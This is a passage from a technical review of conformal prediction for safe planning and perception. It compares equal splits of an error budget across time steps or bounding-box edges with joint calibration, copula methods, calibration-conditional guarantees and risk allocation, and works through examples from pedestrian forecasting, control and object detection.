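For the pedestrians, the over-coverage is 4.45 percentage points. Rounding the rank to a whole number accounts for 1.9 points, reducing the total from 5% to 3.1%, and overlapping misses account for 2.5, reducing it further to 0.55%. A calibration set of only 399 trajectories, the minimum for a 0.25% share, would have had no rounding loss. For the jet, rounding has almost no effect, and overlap accounts for all 4.3 points.

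The last row of the table is the sum of the miss probabilities divided by the share of trajectories with a miss. In both studies, trajectories with at least one miss had misses at more than a quarter of their steps on average.

The pedestrian figure of 5.6 is less certain than 100 trials might suggest, because all the trials reshuffle the same 1,291 trajectories and only the largest errors at each step affect the result. The equal split missed an average of only about 3.5 of the 645 validation trajectories per trial, so a few unusual trajectories could change the figure considerably. Joint calibration also covered slightly more than expected in both studies. With 596 scores, the rank rule gives an average coverage of 95.1% for the pedestrians, compared with the observed 95.58%. Joint calibration doesn't use a union bound, so a union bound can't explain the difference.

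Tonkens, Sun and colleagues found a similar overlap in a much larger study of real pedestrians, *Scalable Safe Long-Horizon Planning in Dynamic Environments*. They used 240,896 recordings from places such as universities, shops and train stations, a tenth of them for calibration. With a 10% error budget split over 12 steps, the regions covered 98.4% of test trajectories. Rounding is negligible with about 24,000 calibration examples, so the chances of a miss at each step add up to almost exactly 10%. Only 1.6% of trajectories had a miss, which implies that those trajectories averaged about six missed steps out of 12.

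Errors do not always overlap this much. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) compares the two methods on Kalman filters, which track a changing state from noisy measurements. The tests used simulated systems with one state variable, 100 time steps and a 5% budget. The equal split had 8,000 calibration trajectories, enough to make rounding negligible.

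| System | Trajectories missed, equal split | Trajectories missed, joint calibration | Extra width of the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | 3.1% | 5.0% | 6% |
| Linear, heavier-tailed noise | 3.2% | 4.7% | 10% |
| Nonlinear | 5.0% | 4.7% | none |
| Nonlinear, with a wrong model in the filter | 2.5% | 4.8% | under 1% |

In the nonlinear system, the union bound was practically exact even with 100 terms, probably because a filter receives a new measurement at every step, so a large error soon fades. In Cleaveland and colleagues' study, by contrast, all 20 pedestrian forecasts rely on the same observations. A robot that replans at every step also uses new observations for each one-step forecast, so the union bound behind its closed-loop guarantee may be tighter than the pedestrian study suggests.

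Weisman and colleagues also tested weights from a linear complementarity program. In the linear system with normal noise, the resulting regions were wide and missed only 0.37% of trajectories. This result is little evidence about the weights, because a threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores misses about 5% of new trajectories whatever the weights are. The researchers probably did not calibrate this baseline the way Cleaveland and colleagues describe.

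### Why the tails decide the size of the regions

Over-coverage was almost the same in the two studies, but joint calibration shrank the regions more for the pedestrians than for the jet. Cleaveland and colleagues plot the region sizes but don't give numerical values. They attribute the larger reduction to the longer tail of the pedestrian errors, meaning that very large errors are more common relative to typical ones. To check this, they compared the error exceeded 5% of the time with the error exceeded 5%/T of the time, and found a much larger gap for the pedestrians.

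The example of 60 predictions showed the same effect for errors that rise and fall together. With 20 steps, the equal split gives each step an error probability of 0.25%, when each could have the full 5% if the errors rose and fell together. For normally distributed errors, this makes the radius 3.02 standard deviations instead of 1.96, about 1.5 times as large as necessary. For a power-law tail of index 2, where the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x², the radius is √20, or about 4.5, times as large as necessary.

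Real errors overlap only partly, so joint calibration can't allow every step a 5% miss rate. If trajectories with at least one miss average 5.6 misses, each of 20 steps can miss about 1.4% of the time before 5% of trajectories have a miss. The 1.4% is rough because the overlap may change as the radii shrink, but it gives a more realistic idea than 5% of how conservative the union bound is.

| Distribution of the errors | Radius at 0.25% relative to 5% | Radius at 0.25% relative to 1.4% |
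|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Exponential | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Power law of index 2 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

The number of steps matters much more when tails are heavy. If errors coincide perfectly, going from 20 to 100 steps raises the normal factor from 1.5 to 1.8 and the power-law factor from 4.5 to 10. Weisman and colleagues found only a small extra width because their errors overlapped little and most of their systems had light tails.

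The difference between the pedestrians and the jet also comes partly from the units. Cleaveland and colleagues plot areas for the pedestrians, who move in two dimensions, and widths for the jet's altitude. A radius 1.5 times as large gives a circle with 2.25 times the area, so the same loss looks bigger in the pedestrian plot. Their comparison of percentiles does not have this problem and still shows the longer tail.

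Tonkens and colleagues measured what the extra area costs a planner. Compared with the equal split, their method halved the total area of the regions along a trajectory, from 403.8 to 204.2 square metres, with 92.6% coverage. They then planned paths through 1,000 test scenes with five pedestrians each:

| Regions used by the planner | Collisions | Distance from the goal at the end |
|---|---|---|
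| None, point forecasts only | 37.7% | 0.6 m |
| Equal split | 0.8% | 9.5 m |
| Tonkens and colleagues' method | 1.1% | 5.8 m |

The smaller regions let the robot get much closer to its goal with almost the same number of collisions. But the 10% budget applies to a single pedestrian, and a union bound over five pedestrians would guarantee only that the chance of a miss in a scene is at most 50%. The collision rates in the test were low, well below what either method guarantees.

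### Copulas

Tonkens and colleagues used a copula, a function that describes how several quantities vary together, whatever the distribution of each one. They replaced each forecast error with its percentile among the errors at the same step. The copula C(u_1, …, u_T) is then the probability that the percentile at every step t is at most u_t. If the radius for each step t is the error at percentile u_t, this probability is the joint coverage.

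Copulas also give another view of the union bound. Sun and Yu cite a classical pair of limits that hold for every copula:

1 − [(1−u_1) + … + (1−u_T)] ≤ C(u_1, …, u_T) ≤ min(u_1, …, u_T).

Each term 1−u_t is the chance of a miss at step t, so the left side is the union bound. The right side describes errors that rise and fall together perfectly. The union bound holds for any dependence between time steps, so Sun and Yu, and also Tonkens and colleagues, are mistaken when they write that the equal split assumes independence. Independence would give the product u_1 × … × u_T.

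Sun and Yu's method estimates the copula from data. It splits the calibration trajectories in half and uses one half to estimate the distribution of errors at each step. It then converts every error in the other half to a percentile and searches for the lowest levels u_1, …, u_T such that enough of those trajectories stay below the corresponding level at every step.

If every step has the same level u, this is a form of joint calibration. A trajectory stays below u exactly when its largest percentile does, so the score is the maximum percentile over the horizon. Percentiles then replace the weights, because they put early and late errors on the same scale.

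Sun and Yu's main version lets the levels differ between steps, but its proof of coverage has a gap. The proof relies on the rank of the new trajectory among the calibration trajectories. With several free levels there is no single ranking, because swapping one trajectory for another can change which combination of levels the search selects. The search can therefore fit the levels to the data meant to check them. Choosing the ratios between the levels on the first half, and only their overall size on the second, would restore the guarantee. The version with a common level doesn't have this gap, and Sun and Yu found no significant difference in coverage or area between the two versions.

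The copula method's largest improvement over the equal split was on Argoverse, a collection of recorded vehicle trajectories. With 30 steps over three seconds and a 90% target, the equal split covered 98.8% of trajectories with an average area of 396.9, while the copula method covered 90.2% with an area of 126.8. The gain on simulated particles with little noise was smaller than the main results suggest. Those results compare areas of 1.97 and 1.08 from different forecasting networks, but with the same recurrent network the areas were 1.20 and 1.08.

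Both halves of the calibration set have to be large enough, and Sun and Yu recommend the method only when calibration data are abundant. They tested it on 50-day forecasts of COVID-19 cases with only 100 calibration series. Average coverage was 90.5%, but one of the three runs fell below 90%. The comparison with the equal split is not meaningful, because dividing a 10% error budget over 50 days leaves 0.2% per day, which requires at least 499 calibration series. The finite regions reported for the equal split therefore can't have had a valid guarantee.

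*A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) compares the copula method with a plain maximum score and notes that the copula method lacks some coverage properties of split conformal prediction. The maximum score has these properties because it is ordinary conformal prediction with an unusual score.

### Joint calibration with less data

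Recent work has tried to avoid dividing the calibration set. Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, study models that predict several numbers at once, but their method would work equally well for the steps of a trajectory. They take the error in each output, subtract the mean error for that output, divide by the standard deviation, and use the largest result as the score. They estimate these means and standard deviations from the same examples that set the threshold.

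Reusing the data this way works well in large samples but has no guarantee in small ones. The guarantee would return if the means and standard deviations also included the new example's errors, because all n+1 examples would then enter the calculation in the same way. Those errors are unknown, so Fan and Sesia work out the least favourable values they could take. To keep this from making the regions too large, they divide the possible values into many small ranges, find the worst case within each, and report a box that contains all the resulting regions.

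One test of the method used ten simulated outputs with different noise levels, a 90% target and between 30 and 500 calibration examples. Coverage stayed close to 90%, and the regions were the smallest among the methods compared. A copula method that did not split its data had coverage below 90%. When all ten outputs had the same noise level, an unscaled maximum did slightly better, because there were no differences in noise for scaling to correct.

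The noise in these simulations was independent across outputs, so with plenty of data an equal split would have over-covered only slightly. But the equal split needs at least 99 examples to produce a finite region, while joint calibration needs nine.

All these methods need many separate recordings, but sometimes only one long series is available. He and Yang calibrate on past stretches of the same series and give more weight to stretches that began under similar conditions. Their coverage guarantee is approximate, with an error that depends on how quickly the series' dependence on its past fades and how much the stretches overlap. *Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) also models how errors at different horizons vary together, but it guarantees only the long-run rate of coverage.

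Joint coverage at the time steps also leaves out the moments between them. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 19 centimetres between forecasts an eighth of a second apart. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) extends coverage to these moments using a known limit on how fast the state can change. Between two samples, the state must be somewhere it could have reached from the earlier region and from which it can still reach the later one.

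The equal split is still used, mainly because it needs no weights and no second data set. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which describes a controller for a robot that balances on a ball, calibrates each step separately. It names the equal split as the way to cover a whole horizon and notes that this makes the radii larger. With five steps, a 5% budget and normally distributed errors, the radii grow by at most a factor of 1.3.

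## Unequal budgets over a four-step horizon

An equal split gives every time step the same error probability, but a controller rarely needs the same precision at every step. If a plan comes close to a limit only at its end, a wide margin restricts the controller at the last step but not at the first. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) compares three ways of dividing the same 22% budget on a four-step problem. About 6% of trajectories had a miss in each case, but the average input the controller could apply ranged from 0.237 to 0.349.

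Most of the gap between 22% and 6% arises because Calafiore's guarantee applies to the one calibration set the controller uses, not because the union bound is loose.

### A guarantee for one calibration set

A marginal guarantee averages over calibration sets, and a threshold that is right on average is too small for roughly half of them. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) shows this for a car that follows another car. The goal was for at least 85% of calibration sets to keep the car safe over any ten steps with a probability of at least 80%. In 10,000 simulated runs, each with its own calibration set, ordinary conformal thresholds met the 80% target in only 52% of runs. With a stricter threshold, 99.97% of runs met it.

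A calibration-conditional guarantee therefore has two budgets, α and δ. Write V(S) for the chance that the prediction set misses a new example's true value when the calibration set is S. The guarantee is that V(S) ≤ α with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of S. The engineer tolerates miscoverage of up to α in use, and a chance of up to δ of drawing an S for which V(S) exceeds α.

Both numbers follow from a count. Suppose the engineer sorts n calibration errors, sets aside the r largest and uses the next one as the threshold. Now consider the error size that new errors exceed with probability exactly α. The threshold falls below this size only if at most r of the n calibration errors lie above it. The number above it has a binomial distribution, so

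δ = Σ C(n, i) α^i (1−α)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to r.

Equivalently, V(S) has a beta distribution with parameters r+1 and n−r, and its mean is (r+1)/(n+1). This assumes that the errors have no ties and that the calibration examples are independent, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

With 120 examples and the largest error as the threshold (r = 0), the true miscoverage exceeds 4% only if none of the 120 errors falls in the top 4% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.96^120, or about 0.75%. The average miscoverage of this threshold is 1/121, or 0.83%. To be 99.25% sure that the stated level holds for a single calibration set, the engineer therefore has to state 4%, almost five times the average.

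### Adding up both budgets

Calafiore's modular rule combines such guarantees. If step k has a tolerated miscoverage α_k and a chance δ_k of a misleading draw, then with confidence of at least 1 − (δ_1 + … + δ_T), the chance of any miss in a new trajectory is at most α_1 + … + α_T. The proof uses the union bound twice:

- The calibration set is misleading for step k with probability at most δ_k. It is therefore misleading for at least one step with probability at most δ_1 + … + δ_T.
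- If it is misleading for no step, every V_k(S) is at most α_k. The chance that a new trajectory has a miss is then at most V_1(S) + … + V_T(S), and so at most α_1 + … + α_T.

The extra confidence requires more data. With r = 0, step k needs n ≥ ln(1/δ_k) / ln(1/(1−α_k)). For 20 steps and a 5% budget, a marginal guarantee requires at least 399 recordings. Adding 95% confidence, with the 5% chance of a misleading draw split equally over the steps, raises the minimum to 2,394. If each step could use the full 5% chance, 1,197 would be enough. Larger r has no such simple formula, but *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes how to compute the sample size from the inverse of the beta distribution.

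The exact distribution is worth using instead of Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed frequency can stray from the true one. Lee and colleagues used the inequality and had to calibrate at 0.76% to meet their target of 2.2% miscoverage per step, even with 10,000 examples. The exact calculation would have allowed about 1.9% at the same confidence. With the stricter level, their controller planned for the car ahead to brake at 2.10 m/s², compared with about 1.64 for an exact threshold and 1.56 for the marginal one. They also divided the allowed chance of a misleading calibration sample by ten, which was unnecessary because all ten steps use the same threshold.

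### Three divisions of 22%

Calafiore's plant is a simulated system with one state x, an input u and random noise w with a standard deviation of 0.08:

next x = 0.78x + 0.35u + 0.12xu + w.

The predictor is the linear model 0.7799x + 0.3491u, which leaves out the product term. Each calibration task starts from a random state and applies four random inputs between −1 and 1. The nonconformity score at each step is the distance between the predicted and actual outputs.

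For each allocation, Calafiore drew 1,000 calibration sets of 120 tasks and estimated each set's true miscoverage on 5,000 new tasks. The shares in each of the three allocations add up to 22%, and each allocation sets aside six errors in total.

| Allocation | Errors set aside, steps 1 to 4 | Shares, steps 1 to 4 | Confidence | Trajectories with a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 92.6% | 6.2% |
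| Equal | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 5.5% each | 91.0% | 6.1% |
| Decreasing | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% | 92.6% | 6.3% |

Unlucky calibration sets did not come near 22% either. Only one set in a hundred had a miscoverage above about 13%.

Under the beta distribution, a step with r errors set aside misses with an average probability of (r+1)/121. For the increasing allocation, the four probabilities are 1/121, 2/121, 3/121 and 4/121, which add up to 10/121, or 8.3%. The other two allocations have the same sum. Confidence in a single calibration set therefore accounts for almost 14 of the roughly 16 points between 22% and 6%. The remaining drop, from 8.3% to about 6.2%, is the slack of the union bound on misses, which comes from misses that overlap within a trajectory. Trajectories with a miss had about 1.3 missed steps on average, compared with 5.6 of 20 in Cleaveland and colleagues' pedestrian study.

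Splitting the budget does, however, require a larger margin between the guaranteed limit and the average miss rate. If Calafiore had calibrated the largest error over the four steps as a single score, he could have set aside the 19 largest of the 120 scores for a 22% limit at about the same confidence. On average, 20/121, or 16.5%, of trajectories would then have had a miss, leaving a margin of 5.5 points instead of 14. The split needs a larger margin because it relies on several thresholds with only one or two errors above them, and the miscoverage of each is very uncertain relative to its average. More data would shrink this margin. With 12,000 tasks and equal shares, the average per-step misses could add up to about 20.3% under the same 22% guarantee.

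Calafiore ran this kind of joint calibration. He reports, without giving numbers, that its margins were slightly tighter but the same at every step. He considers the freedom to vary the margins across steps an advantage of splitting the error budget, though joint calibration also allows this if the engineer weights the errors.

He also calculated how much independence between the steps would help. With a miscoverage of 5.5% at each of four steps, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.945^4, or about 20.3%, instead of the union bound's 22%. Alternatively, each share could rise to about 6% with the total still at 22%. Either gain would be small, and the errors in this system are not independent, because about 78% of each error carries over to the next step.

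### What the controller gains

To see how the margins affect control, Calafiore fixed the starting output at 0.1 and set an upper limit of 0.7. The controller chose the largest constant input between 0 and 1 that kept the predicted output plus the margin within the limit at all four steps. He then ran the true system 4,000 times with each chosen input.

| Allocation | Mean input | 10th to 90th percentile of input | Mean chance of exceeding the limit |
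|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 0.349 | 0.299 to 0.393 | 1.74% |
| Equal | 0.333 | 0.280 to 0.378 | 1.23% |
| Decreasing | 0.237 | 0.122 to 0.324 | 0.25% |

With a constant input of 0.349, the predicted output rises from 0.20 at step 1 to 0.39 at step 4, so the last step limits how large the input can be. The increasing allocation gives that step the largest share of the budget and sets aside its three largest errors, while the decreasing allocation sets aside none. The mean inputs imply a margin at step 4 of about 0.31 under the increasing allocation and 0.43 under the decreasing one. The input also ranges more widely under the decreasing allocation because its margin at step 4 depends on the largest of 120 errors, which varies a lot between calibration sets.

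The increasing allocation is better only if the engineer accepts the 22% guarantee. It allows more input because its risk is seven times that of the decreasing allocation. The opposite order would suit a plan that approached its limit early and then moved away.

The chance of exceeding the limit is far below even the 6% trajectory miscoverage, because the score counts errors in both directions and only upward errors can break an upper limit. The early steps are also too far from the limit for a typical miss to exceed it. An engineer with only an upper limit could calibrate the signed error, so that none of the error budget is used on downward misses.

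A third reason is that the planned task differs from the calibration tasks, which also leaves a gap in the guarantee. The calibration tasks have random starting states and inputs, while the controller always starts at 0.1 and chooses its input using the calibrated margins. The planned task is therefore not exchangeable with the calibration tasks, and the 22% limit does not formally cover it. The difference helped here because the product term that the predictor ignores is small near the chosen operating point. It would hurt if a controller pushed the system to where its model is least accurate. Calafiore leaves the interaction between calibration and control to future work.

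### Moving budget to the steps that need it

Calafiore chose his three allocations by hand. A bound on coverage offers little help in finding a better allocation. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), for example, proves that equal shares maximise one such bound, but notes that uneven shares may perform better when some steps are harder than others. To choose between allocations, the engineer has to examine how the resulting margins affect the plan.

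Research on planning under random disturbances has done this since 2008, when Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, treated the error budget as a resource to distribute. They consider a linear system with normally distributed noise and several constraints at each step, and require that the chance of violating any of them during the plan is at most Δ. Boole's inequality turns this into one limit per constraint, with limits that add up to Δ. Earlier work had set all the limits equal. Ono and Williams start there and improve the shares in rounds:

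1. Compute the best plan for the current shares. Each share determines a safety margin, so this is an ordinary optimisation problem.
2. Find the constraints that the plan does not press against. For each one, calculate the actual chance of a violation and move the share part of the way down towards it.
3. Divide the freed risk equally among the constraints that the plan does press against, and return to the first step.

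Suppose a 5% budget covers ten constraints with 0.5% each, and the plan is at the limit of two of them. The other eight have an actual violation risk of 0.01% each. If the algorithm moves their shares 30% of the way toward that risk, each falls to 0.353%, which frees about 1.18 percentage points. The two active constraints then get about 1.09% each, and their margins shrink from 2.58 to 2.29 standard deviations.

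A round can never make the plan worse, because the old plan still satisfies every constraint after the second step and the third step only loosens constraints. If the cost is convex and Δ is at most 50%, finding the best shares is a convex problem, so there are no inferior local optima. The iterative method is still not guaranteed to reach the optimum, because it stops once every constraint is active, even if a different division would be better.

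On 237 random problems with a 5% budget, the iterative method's plans had an average failure probability of 3.78%. An older method that bounds the noise with an ellipsoid had a failure probability below 0.001% but used almost four times as much control effort. A sampling method came within 6% of the iterative method's objective value but took 212 seconds per problem, compared with 0.33 seconds for the iterative method. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares iterative allocation with equal shares under a 3% budget. Equal shares left the true risk far below 3%, while iterative allocation brought it very close to 3%.

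These results show that the union bound may cause little of the waste in an equal split. Most of the unused risk was assigned to constraints that the plan never approached, and reallocation recovers it without a tighter bound. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still uses this method, relying on the same sum and adjusting the shares while the controller runs.

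A conformal version would have less freedom to divide the budget. Ono and Williams know the noise distribution, so they can compute the margin for even a very small share. In Calafiore's problem, step 1 is about 0.5 from the limit and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, so a normal model would give that step almost none of the budget. With 120 calibration tasks, the most cautious threshold available is the largest error, and it already requires a share of 4% at 99.25% confidence. The increasing allocation uses this threshold at step 1. To free more budget there, the engineer would need more data or outside knowledge about how large the errors can get.

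### Why the shares must not depend on the calibration data

Ono and Williams can safely reallocate in rounds because they compute their margins from a known distribution. Conformal margins are estimated from data, so an engineer who tries many allocations on one calibration set and keeps the one that permits the largest input will tend to pick an allocation whose thresholds happen to be too small. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, compare choosing the error level after looking at the data to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

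The shares must not depend on the test case either, because conformal coverage is an average over cases. If a planner gave a step a larger share whenever the current scene looked difficult, that step's miscoverage could exceed its average share, because the threshold for a given level misses more often in difficult scenes.

Liang and colleagues' planner, which tunes its confidence levels to keep a path feasible, has this problem. It computes the confidence of each location by counting the calibration errors smaller than the distance to the nearest predicted obstacle, then uses those counts to search for a path. Their theorem adds up the resulting error levels with Boole's inequality, but it assumes that coverage holds at each chosen level. The addition is correct, but the search can select error levels that are lower than the true error probabilities.

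The simplest remedy is to choose the shares on separate data, as Cleaveland and colleagues did with their weights. Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, also use separate data to choose between models, and they keep the exact guarantee. An engineer could run iterative risk allocation on a tuning set, freeze the shares and calibrate on fresh recordings. *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) optimises shares to minimise the average size of a combined prediction set, but defines validity only in the limit of large samples.

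Under the modular rule, the engineer can also choose from a short list of allocations. If the engineer fixes Calafiore's three allocations in advance, the probability that the calibration set is misleading for at least one of them is at most 7.4% + 9.0% + 7.4%, or about 24%. With 76% confidence, all three satisfy the 22% limit, so the engineer can pick any of them after seeing the margins. Regaining the original confidence would require more calibration tasks or larger shares.

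*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) extends this idea to every possible level at once. Its simplest version subtracts √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) from the coverage at every level. With n = 120 tasks and δ = 2.5%, that is 13.5 percentage points, which is more than any step's share of the error budget in Calafiore's experiment, so the method needs far larger calibration sets.

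Gauthier and colleagues avoid the correction by replacing ranks with e-values, which compare the size of the new error with the average error. The level can then depend on the data, but the guarantee becomes that the ratio of the actual miss probability to the chosen level is at most 1 on average. These ratios do not add up over time steps the way probabilities do. Without further assumptions, the guarantee bounds each step's miss probability only by the largest share the rule could ever assign to that step. The regions are also much wider at small levels. For 120 tasks and a 5.5% share, the e-value formula gives a radius of about 21 times the average error, compared with about 2.4 times for an ordinary conformal threshold when the errors are normally distributed.

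## An object detector: budgets inside one perception module

The previous cases divided an error budget among time steps. A camera-based object detector requires a similar division within a single image. For each object it finds, the detector reports a rectangle, called a bounding box, and a class such as "pedestrian" or "truck". Any of the box's four edges can be misplaced, the class can be wrong, and the detector can miss objects.

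The union bound over the four edges of a bounding box is nearly exact. The larger problems are that a guarantee for one object weakens when it has to hold for every object in the image, and that several published guarantees don't cover objects the detector misses.

### The four edges of a box

De Grancey, Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees*, applied conformal prediction to locating pedestrians. They enlarge each reported box so that, with a chosen probability, it contains the whole pedestrian. The nonconformity score for an edge is the number of pixels by which the true box extends beyond the reported one on that side. They split the error budget α equally among the four edges, so with a 10% budget each margin is allowed a 2.5% chance of being too small and requires at least 39 calibration objects. A fixed margin is too wide for small boxes and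 too narrow for large ones, so a second version scales the margins with the width and height of the box.

Calibration requires pairs of true and reported boxes. The usual criterion for pairing is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a typical minimum is 0.5. The calibration set excludes true objects that have no matching reported box.

Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, tested an equal split on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and on Cityscapes and BDD100k, two collections of street scenes. They give each coordinate an interval with an upper and a lower limit. With a 10% budget and intervals of fixed width, the averages over six classes of people and vehicles were:

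| Images | Boxes with all four coordinates covered | The same for large boxes | Mean interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 94.0% | 86.0% | 102.7 pixels |
| Cityscapes | 92.8% | 87.9% | 84.8 pixels |
| BDD100k | 91.3% | 76.6% | 51.5 pixels |

BDD100k has the most calibration objects, so rounding has the least effect there and the four miss probabilities should add up to almost 10%. Since 8.7% of boxes had at least one miss, those boxes averaged about 1.15 missed coordinates. On COCO, some of the over-coverage comes from rounding. The data include only 283 buses, about half of them used for calibration, and with so few objects, rounding alone can reduce a 10% budget to about 8.5%.

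The low coverage of large boxes matters more for a vehicle, because large boxes often belong to nearby objects. Dividing each error by the disagreement among five detectors raised coverage of large boxes on BDD100k to 93.0% but lowered coverage of small ones from 99.9% to 87.4%. The mean width rose to 63.7 pixels.

For their main results, the researchers replaced the equal split with a joint correction from *Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023). Like Sun and Yu's copula method with a common level, it calibrates jointly, using ranks instead of weights. Each object's score is its highest rank among the four coordinates. Unlike the copula method, it does not split the calibration data.

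Suppose there are 99 calibration objects and the budget is 10%. The equal split uses the 98th smallest error for each coordinate. If the four errors rise and fall together, max-rank uses the 90th, which gives a much smaller box. If the errors are independent, max-rank almost always uses the 97th. But each new error has a 3% chance of exceeding the 97th of 99, so the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5%, which is over the budget.

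The budget was 10%, so the guarantee fails slightly in this example. Timans and colleagues offer a proof that max-rank preserves coverage, but without a data split, the ranks and the threshold come from the same objects. Their simulations show that independent errors require roughly 100 calibration examples per coordinate, or 400 for a box.

Small samples may explain the COCO results. With max-rank and a standard detector, Timans and colleagues report a mean width of 55.5 pixels and 88% coverage, below the 90% target. That width is far below the equal split's 102.7 pixels, but the two averages may cover different classes. A comparison of intervals that only extend boxes outwards is more controlled. There, max-rank had a mean width of 85.4 pixels with 88% coverage, and the best earlier method had 87.6 pixels with 91%. Some of this small gain reflects max-rank's lower coverage.

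The gains can be larger when a model predicts more quantities. In the max-rank experiments on tabular data, joint calibration narrowed the intervals by 31% for three measures of website traffic, 15% for eight river flows and 29% for 16 product prices. Its coverage was 90% to 91%, compared with 92% to 96% for the equal split.

### Adding the class label

Box errors differ between classes, so Timans and colleagues calibrate the margins separately for each class. To choose a margin, the system then has to know the class, which the detector may get wrong. Their method deals with this in two steps:

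1. For each class, calibrate a threshold on the predicted probability so that at least 99% of objects in that class pass it. The label set for a new object contains every class that passes its own threshold.
2. For each coordinate, use the largest margin among the classes in the label set.

Suppose the label set for a vehicle is {truck, bus}, and the margins for its left edge are 14 pixels for trucks and 22 for buses. The method uses the larger margin, 22 pixels. If the true class is in the label set, the margin used is therefore at least as large as the one calibrated for that class.

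An error therefore occurs only if the label set omits the true class or the true class's own margins are too small. The union bound limits the probability of an error to 1% + 10% = 11%, so the label and the box are both covered with a probability of at least 89%. Timans and colleagues instead multiply 0.99 × 0.90 to get 89.1%, arguing that two calibrations in sequence are independent. But the errors can still be dependent, since a half-hidden bus is hard both to classify and to locate. Assuming independence raises the guarantee by only 0.1 percentage points here, so there is little reason to do it.

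The 1% share for labels is worthwhile. The detector distinguishes 80 classes, and with this share the label sets contained at most four on average. With no allowance for label errors, every set had to contain all 80 classes and every box needed the margins of the hardest class, which made the boxes much larger. Using only the most likely class gave small boxes, but the true class was missing too often. However, a 1% share for each class requires at least 99 calibration objects in that class, which can be hard to collect for rare classes.

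### Every object in the image

A planner has to avoid all the objects around it, so a guarantee for one object is not enough. Suppose an image contains 20 objects, and each enlarged box has a 10% chance of a miss. Then an average of two boxes per image are wrong. If the misses were independent, about 88% of such images would have at least one miss.

To limit the chance of any miss in the image to 10%, the engineer can divide the budget further:

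| What must hold jointly | Events | Share of each event | Minimum calibration objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four coordinates of one object | 4 | 2.5% | 39 |
| Four coordinates and the label of one object | 5 | 2% | 49 |
| Four coordinates of 20 objects | 80 | 0.125% | 799 |
| Four coordinates and the labels of 20 objects | 100 | 0.1% | 999 |

For normally distributed errors, reducing the share from 2.5% to 0.125% makes each outward margin about 1.5 times as large. With heavy tails, the factor can be several times higher, as it was for 20 time steps.

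The minimum of 799 objects also assumes that objects are exchangeable, which is doubtful for objects in the same image. Suppose the 799 objects come from about 40 crowded images, and fog or glare affects everything in an image equally. A new image is then the worst of the 41 with probability 1/41, or 2.4%. If it is, the errors on all its objects can exceed every calibration error, so the chance of a miss can be about 20 times the 0.125% share. Taking only one object from each image would avoid this, but would require 799 images.

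The number of objects in an image varies and is unknown in advance, but for a guarantee that averages over all images, the engineer needs only the mean. BDD100k has about 12 annotated objects of the six classes per image. If 0.83% of objects have a miss, an image has 0.1 misses on average, so at most 10% of images can have any. This is the same argument as the union bound, with a random number of events.

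Such an average can be low even when the risk in crowded scenes is high. At the same miss rate, the bound for an image with 20 objects is about 17%, and the miss rate may be higher when objects block one another from view. As in the pedestrian case, the calibration scenes should be similarly crowded. Setting the share from the number of boxes the detector reports would not be enough to solve the problem, because the detector may report fewer boxes when it is performing poorly.

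The alternative is to treat each image as one calibration example. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) call the resulting guarantee image-level rather than object-level, and point out that it does not require objects in the same image to be independent. The largest error in an image can serve as its score, as with the pedestrian scenes, so a 10% budget requires only nine images, however many objects they contain.

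An image-level guarantee does not always cover every object. Andéol and colleagues control the average of a loss, which scores the errors in each image from 0 to 1. One of their losses is the fraction of objects whose boxes are not fully covered. If its average is 5%, every image with 20 objects could have one miss. Another loss equals 1 whenever fewer than a chosen proportion of the boxes are covered. Setting that proportion to 100% limits the probability that an image has any miss, which is the guarantee a planner needs.

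A planner may not need every object in view, so the engineer could restrict the guarantee to objects within, say, 30 metres, which reduces the number of events. The restriction should use the true distance in the calibration data, because using the estimated distance would exclude a nearby pedestrian whom the detector placed too far away.

### Objects the detector never reports

Enlarging the reported boxes does not protect a pedestrian the detector missed. Timans and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only detected objects, and Cyusa Mukama (2024) lists the same limitation for a copula-based method in *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions*.

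Suppose a detector reports 92% of pedestrians, and 90% of the reported ones are inside their enlarged boxes. Then 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8% of all pedestrians are covered, so the exact error is 17.2%. The union bound has to include both the 8% error from missed detections and the 10% error from boxes, which gives 18%. Enlarging the reported boxes further does not reliably reduce the 8%. Lowering the confidence score required to report a box can reduce it, but also produces more false alarms.

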